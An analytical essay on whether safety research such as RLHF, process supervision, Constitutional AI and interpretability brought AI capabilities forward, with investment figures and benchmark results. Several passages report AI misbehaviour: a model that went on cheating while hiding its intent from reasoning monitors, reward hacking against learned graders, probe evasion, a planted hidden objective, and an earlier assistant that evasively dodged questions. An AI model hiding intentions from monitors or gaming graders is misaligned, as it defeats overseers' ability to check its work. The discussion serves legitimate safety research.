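- September 2022: DeepMind published Sparrow, a chatbot that it trained with RLHF to be helpful and to follow a list of rules. A senior member of the team was Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's work on RLHF for language models before moving to DeepMind.

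Instruction following clearly did not depend on OpenAI's work, since two outside teams published it within weeks of each other using a simpler method. Google also had a capable chatbot that used human ratings without reinforcement learning. However, Schulman thought Google's Meena and LaMDA were better at playing characters than at practical tasks such as improving computer code.

The evidence is weaker for RLHF on large models. Habryka was wrong that only Anthropic had followed OpenAI, since DeepMind had built Sparrow. But Sparrow supports his broader point, because he had asked for examples from teams whose work did not derive from OpenAI's. The Darmstadt project is the best example of independent work on language, but it was an academic experiment in summarising, very different from a chatbot that millions of people would use.

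Christiano's main candidate was Schulman, who he thought would obviously have built RLHF or something equally good. Schulman specialised in reinforcement learning and, by his own account, moved his team to language models after GPT-3. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety and might have stayed away if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercialisation. This is hard to settle from the record because Schulman worked at the company that already had RLHF.

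Some kind of chat product seems to have been likely. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, Altman recalls that OpenAI had discussed a chatbot before it began selling access to GPT-3, and later noticed developers chatting with models on a page meant for testing them. But few people foresaw how popular ChatGPT would be. Only about 10 percent of roughly 50 early testers used it every day, according to The Verge (2024). Rivals' rush to build chatbots in 2023 is therefore poor evidence that they would have done so at the same time without ChatGPT.

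### Checking the guesses against later figures

Habryka's total of $200–500 billion for 2023 was reasonable. An early edition of Stanford's AI Index put corporate investment in AI that year at about $189 billion, which included deals such as acquisitions and funding rounds but not most of what companies spent on their own data centres. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* puts the largest data centre companies' capital spending in 2023 at $154 billion. Only part of that was for AI, but adding even a small part of it to the AI Index figure brings the total within his range. One commenter had thought his numbers were inflated and guessed that the major companies would spend closer to $50 billion.

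The first year brought no visible jump in the companies' total spending.

| Year | Capital spending by the largest data centre companies |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $159 billion |
| 2023 | $154 billion |
| 2024 | $241 billion |
| 2025 | $416 billion |
| 2026 | $777 billion |

These figures from Vanguard do not rule out an extra $10 billion for AI in 2023, because companies could have moved money from other projects, and probably did move some. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes a surge in sales of AI computing power that year, followed by growth of about 2.5-fold a year from 2024. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that corporate AI investment more than doubled in 2025, and Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* gives the new total as $581.69 billion.

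It is harder to say how much of this growth came from ChatGPT. An analyst at Synergy Research Group told CIO Dive that data centre spending had "ballooned" since ChatGPT's launch. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* measures the growth from GPT-4, which came out three and a half months after ChatGPT, and finds a rate of 70 percent a year. Yearly figures cannot show which release started the growth. Microsoft's interest also began before either release, since it had seen GPT-4 in the summer of 2022.

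OpenAI's plans offer a better way to estimate what ChatGPT changed. Altman told Stratechery that OpenAI had meant to launch a chatbot with GPT-4, which it still expected to release in January 2023. GPT-4 came out in mid-March, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. Altman thought that launching the chatbot with GPT-4 would have caused an even bigger sensation. If so, ChatGPT started the boom at most about 15 weeks earlier than GPT-4 would have.

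Suppose that the boom made AI progress faster by a fraction *f*, and that ChatGPT started it *T* weeks early. Every later milestone then arrives *T* × *f*/(1 + *f*) weeks sooner. With *T* = 15, Christiano's estimate of one to four weeks implies that the boom sped up progress by about 7 to 36 percent. Habryka's lower estimate of eight weeks would require the boom to more than double the speed of progress. His upper estimate of 16 weeks is impossible in this model, because no milestone can move by more than 15 weeks. The calculation assumes that GPT-4 would have arrived on the same date without ChatGPT.

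A small shift in timing can involve a lot of money. Capital spending in the table rose by $87 billion between 2023 and 2024. Starting that rise 15 weeks earlier would add roughly $25 billion to 2024 spending. The same method gives $50 billion for 2025 and $100 billion for 2026. Habryka's $10 billion may therefore be too low, even if his estimate in weeks is too high. Christiano had suggested measuring how much investment ChatGPT brought forward and by how long, which avoids treating all of this money as new.

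Habryka's multiplier of three to five is harder to check. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* concludes that most AI computing power probably goes to users other than the leading laboratories, which means that much of the boom's spending did not directly fund the pursuit of AGI. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power has grown faster than the world total, which fits Habryka's view that the boom's money was more focused on AGI than earlier AI investment was.

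The 15-week limit applies to the decision to release ChatGPT, and RLHF itself could have had a smaller or larger effect. If repeated supervised training would have come as close to RLHF as Schulman thought, OpenAI might have lost only the time it took to collect the edited answers. If GPT-4 would have behaved like Sydney without RLHF, the boom might have been delayed until someone else found a way to control it, and no team outside OpenAI's circle had yet shown that it could control a large model with RLHF.

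## Process supervision and AI feedback

RLHF depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. People often can't do this for a long proof or a large program, so safety researchers have looked for ways to oversee work that is hard to check. Process supervision rewards each step of a model's reasoning instead of only the final answer. AI feedback replaces the human rater with a model that applies written principles. Companies have used AI feedback widely to make models more capable, but process supervision seems to have contributed little to the first reasoning models.

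### How step labels train a verifier

A model rewarded only for results may learn to get them by means its developers would never approve. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of systems that subtly manipulate people to raise a metric. Rewarding steps that a person has understood and approved should make this less likely. Step labels also serve the more ordinary purpose of showing where a solution went wrong.

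The best-known experiment comes from OpenAI. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, had GPT-4 write step-by-step solutions to problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. People marked the steps as positive, negative or neutral, which produced about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. The team then fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4 to predict these labels. The resulting verifier estimates the probability *p* that each step is correct, and its score for a solution with *n* steps is

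*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ.

Ten steps at 0.98 each give a score of 0.82. If the verifier rates one of them at 0.3 instead, the score falls to 0.25.

For comparison, the team trained a second verifier on final answers, which a program could check without human help. GPT-4 wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each problem, each verifier scored them, and the researchers counted how often the highest-scoring solution had the right answer. They did not use the scores to train the model that wrote the solutions.

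### What the experiments found

The table shows the percentage of problems solved with each way of choosing an answer. Majority voting picks the most common answer, so it needs no verifier. The exams were newer than GPT-4's training data.

| Test | Step verifier | Final-answer verifier | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (500 problems) | 78.2 | 72.4 | 69.6 |
| AP Calculus (45) | 86.7 | 68.9 | 80.0 |
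| AP Chemistry (60) | 80.0 | 68.9 | 71.7 |
| AP Physics (45) | 86.7 | 77.8 | 82.2 |
| AMC 10/12 competitions (84) | 53.2 | 49.1 | 32.8 |

The step verifier scored highest on all four exams, but the size of its advantage depends on the baseline. On three of them, the final-answer verifier did worse than a simple vote, so a developer without step labels would have done better by voting. In calculus, using the vote as the baseline reduces the gain from 17.8 points to 6.7 points (three questions).

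The two verifiers had also been trained on different sets of solutions. For a fairer comparison, Lightman and colleagues trained small models on identical solutions, using the large step verifier in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data, partly because a program that checks only final answers marks a solution as correct even when it reaches the right number through bad reasoning.

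Davidson and colleagues based their compute-equivalent gain of about 8 on these small models, where step labels added roughly 8 points. Using 200 times as much pre-training compute had raised the score with a final-answer verifier by about 20 points, from 52 to 72 percent, so the gain is 200^(8/20), or about 8. The same formula gives 4.6 for the 5.8-point gap between the two large verifiers. Either number applies to a system that writes hundreds of solutions and keeps one, and is weak evidence about a model that answers once. The extra training took only about 0.001 percent of GPT-4's pre-training compute, but labelling 800,000 steps at five seconds each would take more than 1,100 hours.

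The clearest evidence of a safety benefit comes from an older study, in which Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on primary school word problems and asked people to look for mistakes in solutions whose final answers were right. These mistakes matter for safety because checking the answer won't reveal them. The best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers made such mistakes in 12.4 percent of its solutions with right answers, compared with 3.8 percent for the best process-based model. The two approaches had similar final-answer accuracy, so this looks like differential progress.

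There are two reasons for caution. Raters looked at only 200 solutions per model and often disagreed, so the 12.4 percent figure could be anywhere from 2.1 to 22.8 percent, depending on whether one or both had to object. Much of the benefit was also available without step labels. Rewarding the model with a verifier trained only on final answers cut hidden mistakes to 5.5 percent, apparently because that verifier had learned to recognise sound reasoning by itself.

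### The negative alignment tax

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) reported that the method had a negative alignment tax, "at least in the math domain", meaning that the safer method also performed better. OpenAI hoped this would encourage developers to adopt it, since competition pushes them to release their most capable model.

"Negative alignment tax" is a favorable term for a capability externality. Whether it is good news depends on how much the technique also improves safety, and OpenAI's experiment measured only how often the verifier picked a right answer. A reply to a LessWrong post about the work, also titled *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, objected that the results were about capabilities and related to safety only by analogy. That seems right. Hendrycks and Mazeika had asked researchers to report both a safety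 number and a capability number, and OpenAI reported only a capability number.

The MathGen team's stated purpose was also to improve capabilities. In *Improving Mathematical Reasoning with Process Supervision*, a talk for OpenAI's forum, Lightman (2023) says the team was trying to make language models better at hard reasoning problems, and discusses alignment near the end as an implication of the work. A team with this goal would probably have built better verifiers even if nobody had made a safety argument for them.

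The safety argument for process supervision has weakened since 2023. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) called process supervision "inherently safer" because it directly rewards an aligned chain of thought. In *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI said it could not train its reasoning model's chain of thought to comply with policies or please users, because it wanted to read the unaltered reasoning for signs of trouble. In 2025, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, and the model often kept cheating but stopped mentioning it. OpenAI can consistently hold both positions, because marking an algebra step as wrong is different from punishing a bad intention. But approving each step is clearly not enough to make the reasoning honest.

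### Did step rewards lead to reasoning models?

OpenAI released an early version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. At least five of the 21 people OpenAI lists as foundational contributors to o1's reasoning research had worked on process supervision. Lightman, Vineet Kosaraju, Karl Cobbe and Ilya Sutskever worked on the 2023 experiment, and Francis Song worked on the DeepMind study.

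OpenAI and its researchers describe no role for step labels in their accounts of how o1 came about. OpenAI describes large-scale reinforcement learning through which the model learned to recognise its mistakes and try other approaches. In the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, Lightman, who had spent most of his time at the company on mathematics, recalls that the new method scored higher than "any of our bespoke systems". He says the model had also begun to stop, write that something was wrong and go back, which he had long hoped to see. Brown says this behaviour emerged almost by itself once the model could think for longer.

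The scores are consistent with that account. On MATH, o1 reached 94.8 percent with a single attempt per problem, compared with 78.2 percent when the step verifier chose from 1,860 attempts by GPT-4, although the two models differ in many other ways. OpenAI still used a verifier of some kind as an optional addition. On the AIME competition, o1 averaged 74 percent with one attempt and 93 percent when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. OpenAI has not said whether that function learned from steps or from final answers, and *o1: A Technical Primer* notes that the company has said little about how o1 works in general.

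DeepSeek was more open. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a model that learned to reason from rewards for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right format. For each question the model writes 16 answers, and a program checks them. The training then reinforces or discourages each answer according to its advantage,

*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group),

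where *r* is the answer's reward. Suppose that all 16 answers have the right format, and that four are correct and get 1 point while the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every step in an answer shares its number, so the training reinforces a bad step whenever the answer happens to come out right. That is exactly the fault that process supervision targets, yet the model still made its large gains on the AIME, ending at 77.9 percent in the expanded version of the report.

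DeepSeek had also tried process rewards, and lists them among its unsuccessful attempts. In general reasoning, it is hard to say where one step ends and the next begins. It is also hard to judge whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Training a model against a learned verifier also leads to reward hacking. DeepSeek found step verifiers good at ranking finished answers, which is how OpenAI had used them, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale training. It adds that its failures do not prove the approach can't work.

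DeepSeek published four months after o1, so it knew that such a model was possible. It repeated the training on Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before o1, to rule out that its starting model had learned to reason from o1's outputs. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, against 7.9 percent for the ordinary fine-tuned version, so final-answer rewards were evidently enough to produce a reasoning model.

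Process supervision therefore contributed to the first reasoning models mainly through people and know-how. Step rewards may also have helped a little. DeepSeek's 2024 mathematics paper, which introduced the group comparison, found in a smaller experiment that step rewards did somewhat better than final-answer rewards. *Save the Good Prefix* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one of the continuing attempts to make step scores less noisy, reports that most reinforcement learning for reasoning still relies on final answers.

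Some later work has also dropped human approval of each step, which was supposed to make the method safe. In Math-Shepherd, a system from late 2023, a program labels a step by having a model finish the solution from there several times and counting how often it gets the right answer. Training with these labels raised a 7-billion-parameter model's MATH score from 28.6 to 33.0 percent, so they can improve performance just as human labels do. *ScalePRM* (2025) has AI models check each step without known answers, which turns process supervision into a form of AI feedback.

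### Constitutional AI

Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the best-known form of AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022). Their earlier assistant, trained with RLHF, often dodged sensitive questions because raters had rewarded evasive replies. They wanted one that would refuse harmful requests but explain why, and they wanted to collect fewer human labels. The training has two stages:

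1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts designed to draw out harmful replies, such as a request for help getting into a neighbour's wifi. It then criticises its own answer in the light of a written principle, chosen at random from a list of 16, and rewrites the answer. After several rounds, the developer fine-tunes a pre-trained model on the rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones.
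2. The new model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. Another model reads both, along with a principle, and judges which is better. The developer trains a preference model on these judgements and then uses it as the reward, as in RLHF.

People still supplied all the ratings for helpfulness. The AI judge replaced them only for harmlessness.

The first stage made the model less harmful than the helpful-only one, but also less helpful. After the second stage, crowdworkers found it less harmful than Anthropic's RLHF assistant at a given level of helpfulness. This is good evidence of a safety gain, although the test favoured the new model. Anthropic told the crowdworkers to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when both were harmless, while the older assistant had learned from people who preferred the evasive one. Too much training also made the model preachy and prone to adding stock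 reassurances to its answers.

Anthropic did not test whether the method improved knowledge or reasoning, and there is little reason to expect that it did. In a later experiment at Google, Harrison Lee and colleagues (2023) trained models with either AI or human ratings and had people judge the results. The dialogue model trained with AI ratings was harmless 88 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the one trained with human ratings. The two methods were almost equal on helpfulness, with raters preferring the resulting models to a supervised one 63 and 64 percent of the time, respectively. The researchers estimated that AI ratings cost less than a tenth as much as human ratings. This suggests that the gain in capability came from cheaper feedback, which lets a developer train on far more of it, a benefit that a score for one model doesn't measure.

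### From principles to rubrics

An AI model that can judge answers against a principle about harm can also judge them against one about good writing or sound medical advice. DeepSeek has openly used AI feedback for such broader purposes. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model that scores answers to questions with no definite solution, such as creative writing, and names Constitutional AI as the approach DeepSeek followed in using the model's own judgements as feedback. For *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers to everyday requests, four times per pair with the order shuffled, and trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 pairs where the preference was clear.

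In 2025, developers began to replace the judge's overall impression with a rubric, a list of criteria for each task. For a medical question, one criterion might be that the answer tells the patient to seek urgent care. The judge checks each criterion, and the reward is a weighted total. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), from the data company Scale AI, reports scores up to 28 percent higher than those from training with a judge that gave one overall mark. The test was HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors. Moonshot's Kimi K2, also from 2025, learned partly from its own judgements against rubrics. These are real capability gains on tasks where no program can check the answer. They may be somewhat inflated, because language models applied rubrics in both the training and the test, and a model can learn to write answers that such graders score highly.

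Safety teams have used the same tool. In 2024, OpenAI tested rewards based on short written rules about when and how to refuse. The resulting model scored 97.1 on a combined measure of refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

AI feedback is therefore much more strongly linked to current training than process supervision is, but Anthropic's contribution to it was probably replaceable. The GPT-4 technical report, published in March 2023, three months after *Constitutional AI*, describes a reward in which GPT-4 itself classified answers according to a rubric written by people. OpenAI may have read Anthropic's paper first, but it would have had very little time to build on it. Asking a model to grade answers was also an obvious thing to try once models could follow instructions well. It is therefore easier to defend the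 claim that Anthropic's work brought AI feedback forward by months than by years.

### The worry about better graders

Reasoning models have improved fastest on tasks where answers are easy to check. Brown told Sequoia Capital that this was a big factor in o1's strength in science and mathematics, where many problems are hard to solve but have solutions that are easy to recognise. On other tasks, the grader limits progress. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that language models can reliably compare a short answer with a known correct one, but that this doesn't extend well to long-form writing. DeepSeek used its preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because using them for longer risked reward hacking. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also distinguishes easily checked tasks from subjective ones, and says that rewards for outcomes alone may not be enough for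 subjective tasks.

Safety researchers who study how to oversee hard-to-check work are trying to remove this bottleneck, which is one of the main limits on AI capabilities. If they succeed, developers could apply the training that worked for competition mathematics to research, strategy and management.

Work on mathematical proofs shows that the worry is realistic. A proof has no final answer for a program to compare, so a grader has to read the argument. In November 2025, DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2. It had trained a verifier to grade whole proofs against a rubric, added a second check to catch faults the verifier invented, and then used the verifier as the reward for the model that writes proofs. That model reached gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. OpenAI had announced its own gold-medal result that July. Alexander Wei, who worked on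 it, told Scientific American that he was on the MathGen team, which had developed the step verifier. OpenAI hasn't published its method, but DeepSeek's result alone shows that training with a better grader can make a model much better at reasoning.

The reply is that oversight needs the same tool, because people can't supervise a model whose proofs, code or plans they can't judge. If developers train models on such work anyway with poor graders, the models will learn to produce work that looks right, whether or not it is. In a 2024 OpenAI experiment on naturally occurring errors in code, people preferred critiques from a model trained to write them over human-written critiques 63 percent of the time. A company could use that model to find sabotage in another model's code, or to train the next model to write better code.

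The strength of the reply depends on what companies would do without the safety researchers. Companies have strong commercial reasons to want better graders, so they would very likely have built the basic tool anyway, and safety work would have brought it forward only a little. The reply would be more convincing if safety teams could build graders that help with oversight but not with training. The obvious candidate, a grader that holds up when a model tries to fool it, would also help with training. Reward hacking now limits training with learned judges, as DeepSeek's experience and *VeriGate* (2026) both indicate, so developers could train against a more robust grader for longer. A grader that looks only for deception or sabotage would be less useful for training, because it can't tell a brilliant honest answer from a mediocre one.

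## Interpretability

Interpretability researchers study how a model produces its output by examining the numbers inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability, the most ambitious kind, tries to break a network down into parts whose functions people can describe. Safety researchers hope this will expose behaviour that output tests miss, such as deception. But an engineer who learns how a part works may also be able to build a better one. The best-documented example began in 2022, when a finding by Anthropic influenced the design of alternatives to a central component of language models that need less computation. Leading open-weight models now use designs distantly related to those alternatives, although interpretability deserves only a small share of the credit.

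### Induction heads

A transformer reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow it again. If a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry", the head makes "Potter" more likely.

Completing a repeated sequence takes two attention heads in different layers. The first adds to each token some information about the token before it, so "Potter" includes information about "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, the second head finds the token with matching information, "Potter", and copies it. This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones.

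*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) argued that induction heads may account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use earlier text to predict later text. The researchers studied 34 transformers during training. In-context learning improved suddenly when induction heads formed, and changing the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time shifted the improvement to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced in-context learning. For large models, the evidence was mainly correlational.

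The researchers did the work for safety reasons. They hoped that understanding a model's internal structures would help people fix its problems systematically, and they saw a sudden change during training as a chance to study how dangerous abilities might appear abruptly.

Later work supports the causal claim, at least on an artificial task. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), researchers switched off the induction heads in small Qwen models that were learning patterns in made-up sequences. Two models then performed at chance, and a third, with 3 billion parameters, got much worse. Switching off the same number of other heads had little effect.

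### Why attention is expensive

Attention compares each token with every token before it, so a text of *N* tokens takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 comparisons. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 5 billion for 100,000 tokens. The model must also store information about every earlier token as it writes, so its memory use keeps growing.

A state space model stores a summary of fixed size instead. For each input *u*, it updates the summary *x* and calculates an output *y*:

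*x*ᵢ = *A* *x*ᵢ₋₁ + *B* *u*ᵢ

*y*ᵢ = *C* *x*ᵢ + *D* *u*ᵢ

Training sets the values of *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. Each new token takes the same amount of work however long the text is. During training, when the whole text is available at once, a method based on the fast Fourier transform can process all *N* tokens in roughly *N* log₂ *N* steps. For 65,536 tokens, that is about 1 million steps, compared with 4.3 billion for *N*².

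In practice, the saving is much smaller, because chips run attention very efficiently. Hyena, one of the designs described below, was about 100 times faster than an optimised version of attention at that length, but slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens.

The fixed-size summary also has a drawback. The model has to compress all the earlier text into it, and if *A* and *B* are the same for every token, the model can't selectively keep a name and discard a comma.

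### From induction heads to H3 and Hyena

In *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022) used two small tests to investigate why state space models were worse than transformers at language. They connected these tests to the Anthropic research. In the induction head test, a model has to recall the token that followed a special marker. In the associative recall test, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1", then sees "a" again and has to answer "2".

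Existing state space models often failed, so the team designed a layer, H3, that could pass. Its output is

*Q* ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(*K*) ⊙ *V*),

where *Q*, *K* and *V* are three versions of the input and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The shift part remembers the previous token. When "2" arrives just after "a", the inner multiplication lets it through to the diagonal part, which stores it for the rest of the text. When "a" returns, the multiplication by *Q* releases the "2".

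The table shows accuracy on the two tests for small models, and perplexity on ordinary web text for larger ones. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state space designs.

| Design | Induction head test | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity with two attention layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
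| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100.0% | 100.0% | 20.6 | – |

Without attention, H3 closed 3.0 of the 3.4 perplexity points between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. With two ordinary attention layers, both designs beat the transformer, and H3 led Gated State Spaces by only 0.2 points. This smaller lead matters because the models that companies later built were hybrids. The tests were also an imperfect guide to language ability, since S4D did better than Gated State Spaces on both but had worse perplexity.

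Two months later, a team that included some of the same people published *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli et al., 2023), which introduced Hyena, a generalisation of H3, and made the recall test much longer. With 131,000 tokens, Hyena scored 97.2 percent and H3 scored 0.6 percent. On ordinary text, a Hyena model with 355 million parameters came within 0.1 points of a transformer's perplexity, using 3.93 units of training compute to the transformer's 4.77. That is a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.2, or just under six weeks of algorithmic progress at the sixfold annual rate. A smaller Hyena model saved almost no compute.

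The Ermon Group at Stanford wrote in an announcement of Hyena that the work would not have been possible without several earlier advances, including "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". In the same sentence, the group gave equal credit to earlier models for long sequences and to better ways of defining long convolutions.

### What interpretability added

Most of what went into H3 predates the research on induction heads. Albert Gu and others developed modern state space models in 2020 and 2021. Hazy Research (2023), the Stanford laboratory behind H3, wrote that it had been working on longer sequences for two years. Fu and colleagues credit the associative recall test to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and others. They also wrote FlashConv, software unrelated to induction heads that made state space models run faster on ordinary chips. According to *Advancing Intelligent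 Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of the field, FlashConv is a direct ancestor of later software of this kind.

The Anthropic research gave the Stanford team a reason to take a toy test of recall seriously, because it suggested that real language models also rely on recall. The team was right to focus on it. In late 2023, Hazy Research found that recall explained 82 percent of the perplexity gap between attention and a group of designs that use less computation, including Hyena. But the laboratory found this by sorting models' errors on ordinary text, without looking inside a network, and it could probably have reached the same diagnosis that way in 2022.

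H3 came out less than ten months after the Anthropic paper, from a team that already knew about the problem and had the tools and access to the test. A time shift of a few months for H3 seems a reasonable guess, although nobody has published the dated records that would confirm it.

Interpretability deserves even less credit for Mamba, the best-known successor. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) let the current token control how the model updates and reads its summary, so that it can keep one word and ignore the next. They call this selection and motivate it partly with the induction heads test. In their ablation, putting a selective layer into H3's design lowered perplexity from 10.30 to 8.95, and changing the rest of the design to Mamba's lowered it only slightly further, to 8.69.

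Selection was an older idea, however. Gu and Dao relate it to the gates in recurrent networks, which have controlled what information a network retains since the 1990s, and they list designs from 2016 and 2017 among the most closely related. The tests helped show what was missing, but the solution did not come from them.

### The prediction that these designs would not win

A 2023 forum post about H3, *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, called it unlikely that "this type of architecture ends up being the state of the art". Neither H3 nor Hyena became the state of the art. Hyena's descendants have had more success with DNA than with language. However, *Architectures for longer sequences and efficient inference* reports that one of them, the language model StripedHyena, trained more than 50 percent faster than an optimised transformer on sequences of 131,000 tokens.

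The prediction looks much worse for the wider family of layers with a fixed-size memory. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, You and colleagues, 2025) reported the first hybrid with such layers to beat full attention in fair comparisons on both short and long texts. Moonshot then used the hybrid's main component, Kimi Delta Attention, in Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, K3 topped WebDev Arena, a blind coding test, within hours of its launch in July 2026, ahead of every closed model.

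In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka counts 69 such layers out of 93 in both K3 and K3.1 Pro, currently the leading open-weight model. The largest Qwen3.5 model has 45 out of 60, according to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026). IBM's Granite and Nvidia's Nemotron models still use Mamba layers, according to Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the architectures of their best models, so outsiders can't tell whether those models use anything similar.

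All of these models keep some attention layers, and some developers have had trouble with the cheaper alternatives. Raschka's *Beyond Standard LLMs* describes how the Chinese company MiniMax went back to ordinary attention for its M2 model because linear attention (a close relative of state space models) had been inaccurate in reasoning and long conversations. The main attraction of these alternatives is their lower cost. *Foundation Model Engineering* quotes figures showing that Kimi Linear stores up to 75 percent less information and generates text up to six times faster with a million tokens of context. That makes long tasks cheaper, so people can use the model for more of them.

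Kimi Delta Attention descends from Gated DeltaNet, whose designers combined Mamba's kind of gate with an older method, the delta rule. Their layer updates a memory *S* with

*S*ₜ = *α* *S*ₜ₋₁(*I* − *β* *k* *k*ᵀ) + *β* *v* *k*ᵀ.

*k* is a key and *v* is the value to store under it. The first term fades the whole memory by a factor *α* and erases some of what was stored under that key. The second term writes in the new value. Imanol Schlag, Kazuki Irie and Jürgen Schmidhuber brought the delta rule to linear attention in early 2021 and tested it on recalling stored pairs. Anthropic had not yet described induction heads, so the main idea for improving recall in these models would have existed without the interpretability research.

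The recall tests have outlasted H3. *Kaczmarz Linear Attention* (2026) still uses a harder version with several queries to compare new designs. Other researchers have assembled sets of such tests that can screen a design after minutes of training. If interpretability did speed up this field, it probably did so by encouraging designers to use quick tests that predict results that would take more compute to get, and no ablation can measure that effect.

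### Editing, steering and training

Other uses of interpretability act directly on an existing model, so researchers can compare the same model with and without them. In 2022, Kevin Meng, David Bau and others used a method for locating facts inside a model to edit what a model stated, for example so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The editing worked, but Peter Hase and others found in 2023 that the location this method gave for a fact was almost no help in choosing the best layer to edit. Developers can also keep a model's answers up to date without editing it, by letting it search the web.

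In steering, a researcher strengthens or weakens a behaviour by adding a pattern of numbers to a model's internal activity while it runs. An early version raised the TruthfulQA score of Alpaca, a small chat model, from 32.5 to 65.1 percent. TruthfulQA scores closely track general capabilities, so the increase may not be specific to safety. In 2025, Stanford researchers compared steering with simpler methods on a benchmark, AxBench, and found that asking for the behaviour in the prompt worked better than every steering method they tried.

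A more worrying result came later that year, when Constantin Venhoff and others steered ordinary models to reason more like models trained for reasoning. This closed up to 91 percent of the gap in mathematics scores between the two kinds of model, without changing the ordinary models' weights. But the method used a reasoning model to work out when to steer, and someone had to train that model first. The result is therefore stronger evidence that ordinary models already had these abilities than that steering is a less expensive way to get them.

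Researchers have also begun to use interpretability during training. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it malicious in unrelated conversations. In 2025, Helena Casademunt and others found the model's internal directions for unwanted concepts and blocked them during this training. This made misaligned answers about ten times rarer, and the model still learned the task. The same year, Anthropic researchers reduced unwanted personality changes by steering models during fine-tuning, with little or no loss on MMLU. These look like examples of differential progress, although the experiments used fairly small models and few measures of capability.

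In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect facts invented by Google's Gemma 3 12B. It then used the probes' signals as the reward in reinforcement learning to teach the model to correct those inventions. With the probes running alongside it, the trained model was 58 percent less likely to make things up, and it did about as well as before on standard benchmarks. Reducing invented facts is useful for safety and also makes a model easier to sell.

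Training on such signals may also make them less trustworthy. A model could learn to hide its intentions from probes, much as OpenAI's model learned to hide them in its reasoning when the company penalised it for revealing them there. Attackers have already found inputs that cause harmful behaviour and keep probes from detecting it. If training has the same effect, developers will have a better-behaved model but will no longer be able to rely on probes to check it.

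Engineers outside the safety field have also used knowledge of models' internals. In 2023, a team from MIT, Meta and elsewhere noticed that attention heads put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are. Keeping these "attention sinks" in memory let existing models handle very long streams of text. OpenAI built a related mechanism into its open-weight gpt-oss models in 2025. Attention sinks are a clearer example than H3 of an observation about internals being used in a widely used model, but they are not an externality of safety research, because the team was trying to improve efficiency.

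### The safety return

Interpretability has had some practical uses in safety. In January 2026, Google DeepMind researchers reported that probes help detect misuse of Gemini. Anthropic reported a defence against jailbreaks, built partly on probes, that needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier version and wrongly refused very few ordinary requests. Monitoring that needs less computation lowers the alignment tax without making the model more capable.

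Interpretability has also helped people investigate models. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without this access failed. The experiment doesn't show how much interpretability helped, because the successful teams could also search the training data.

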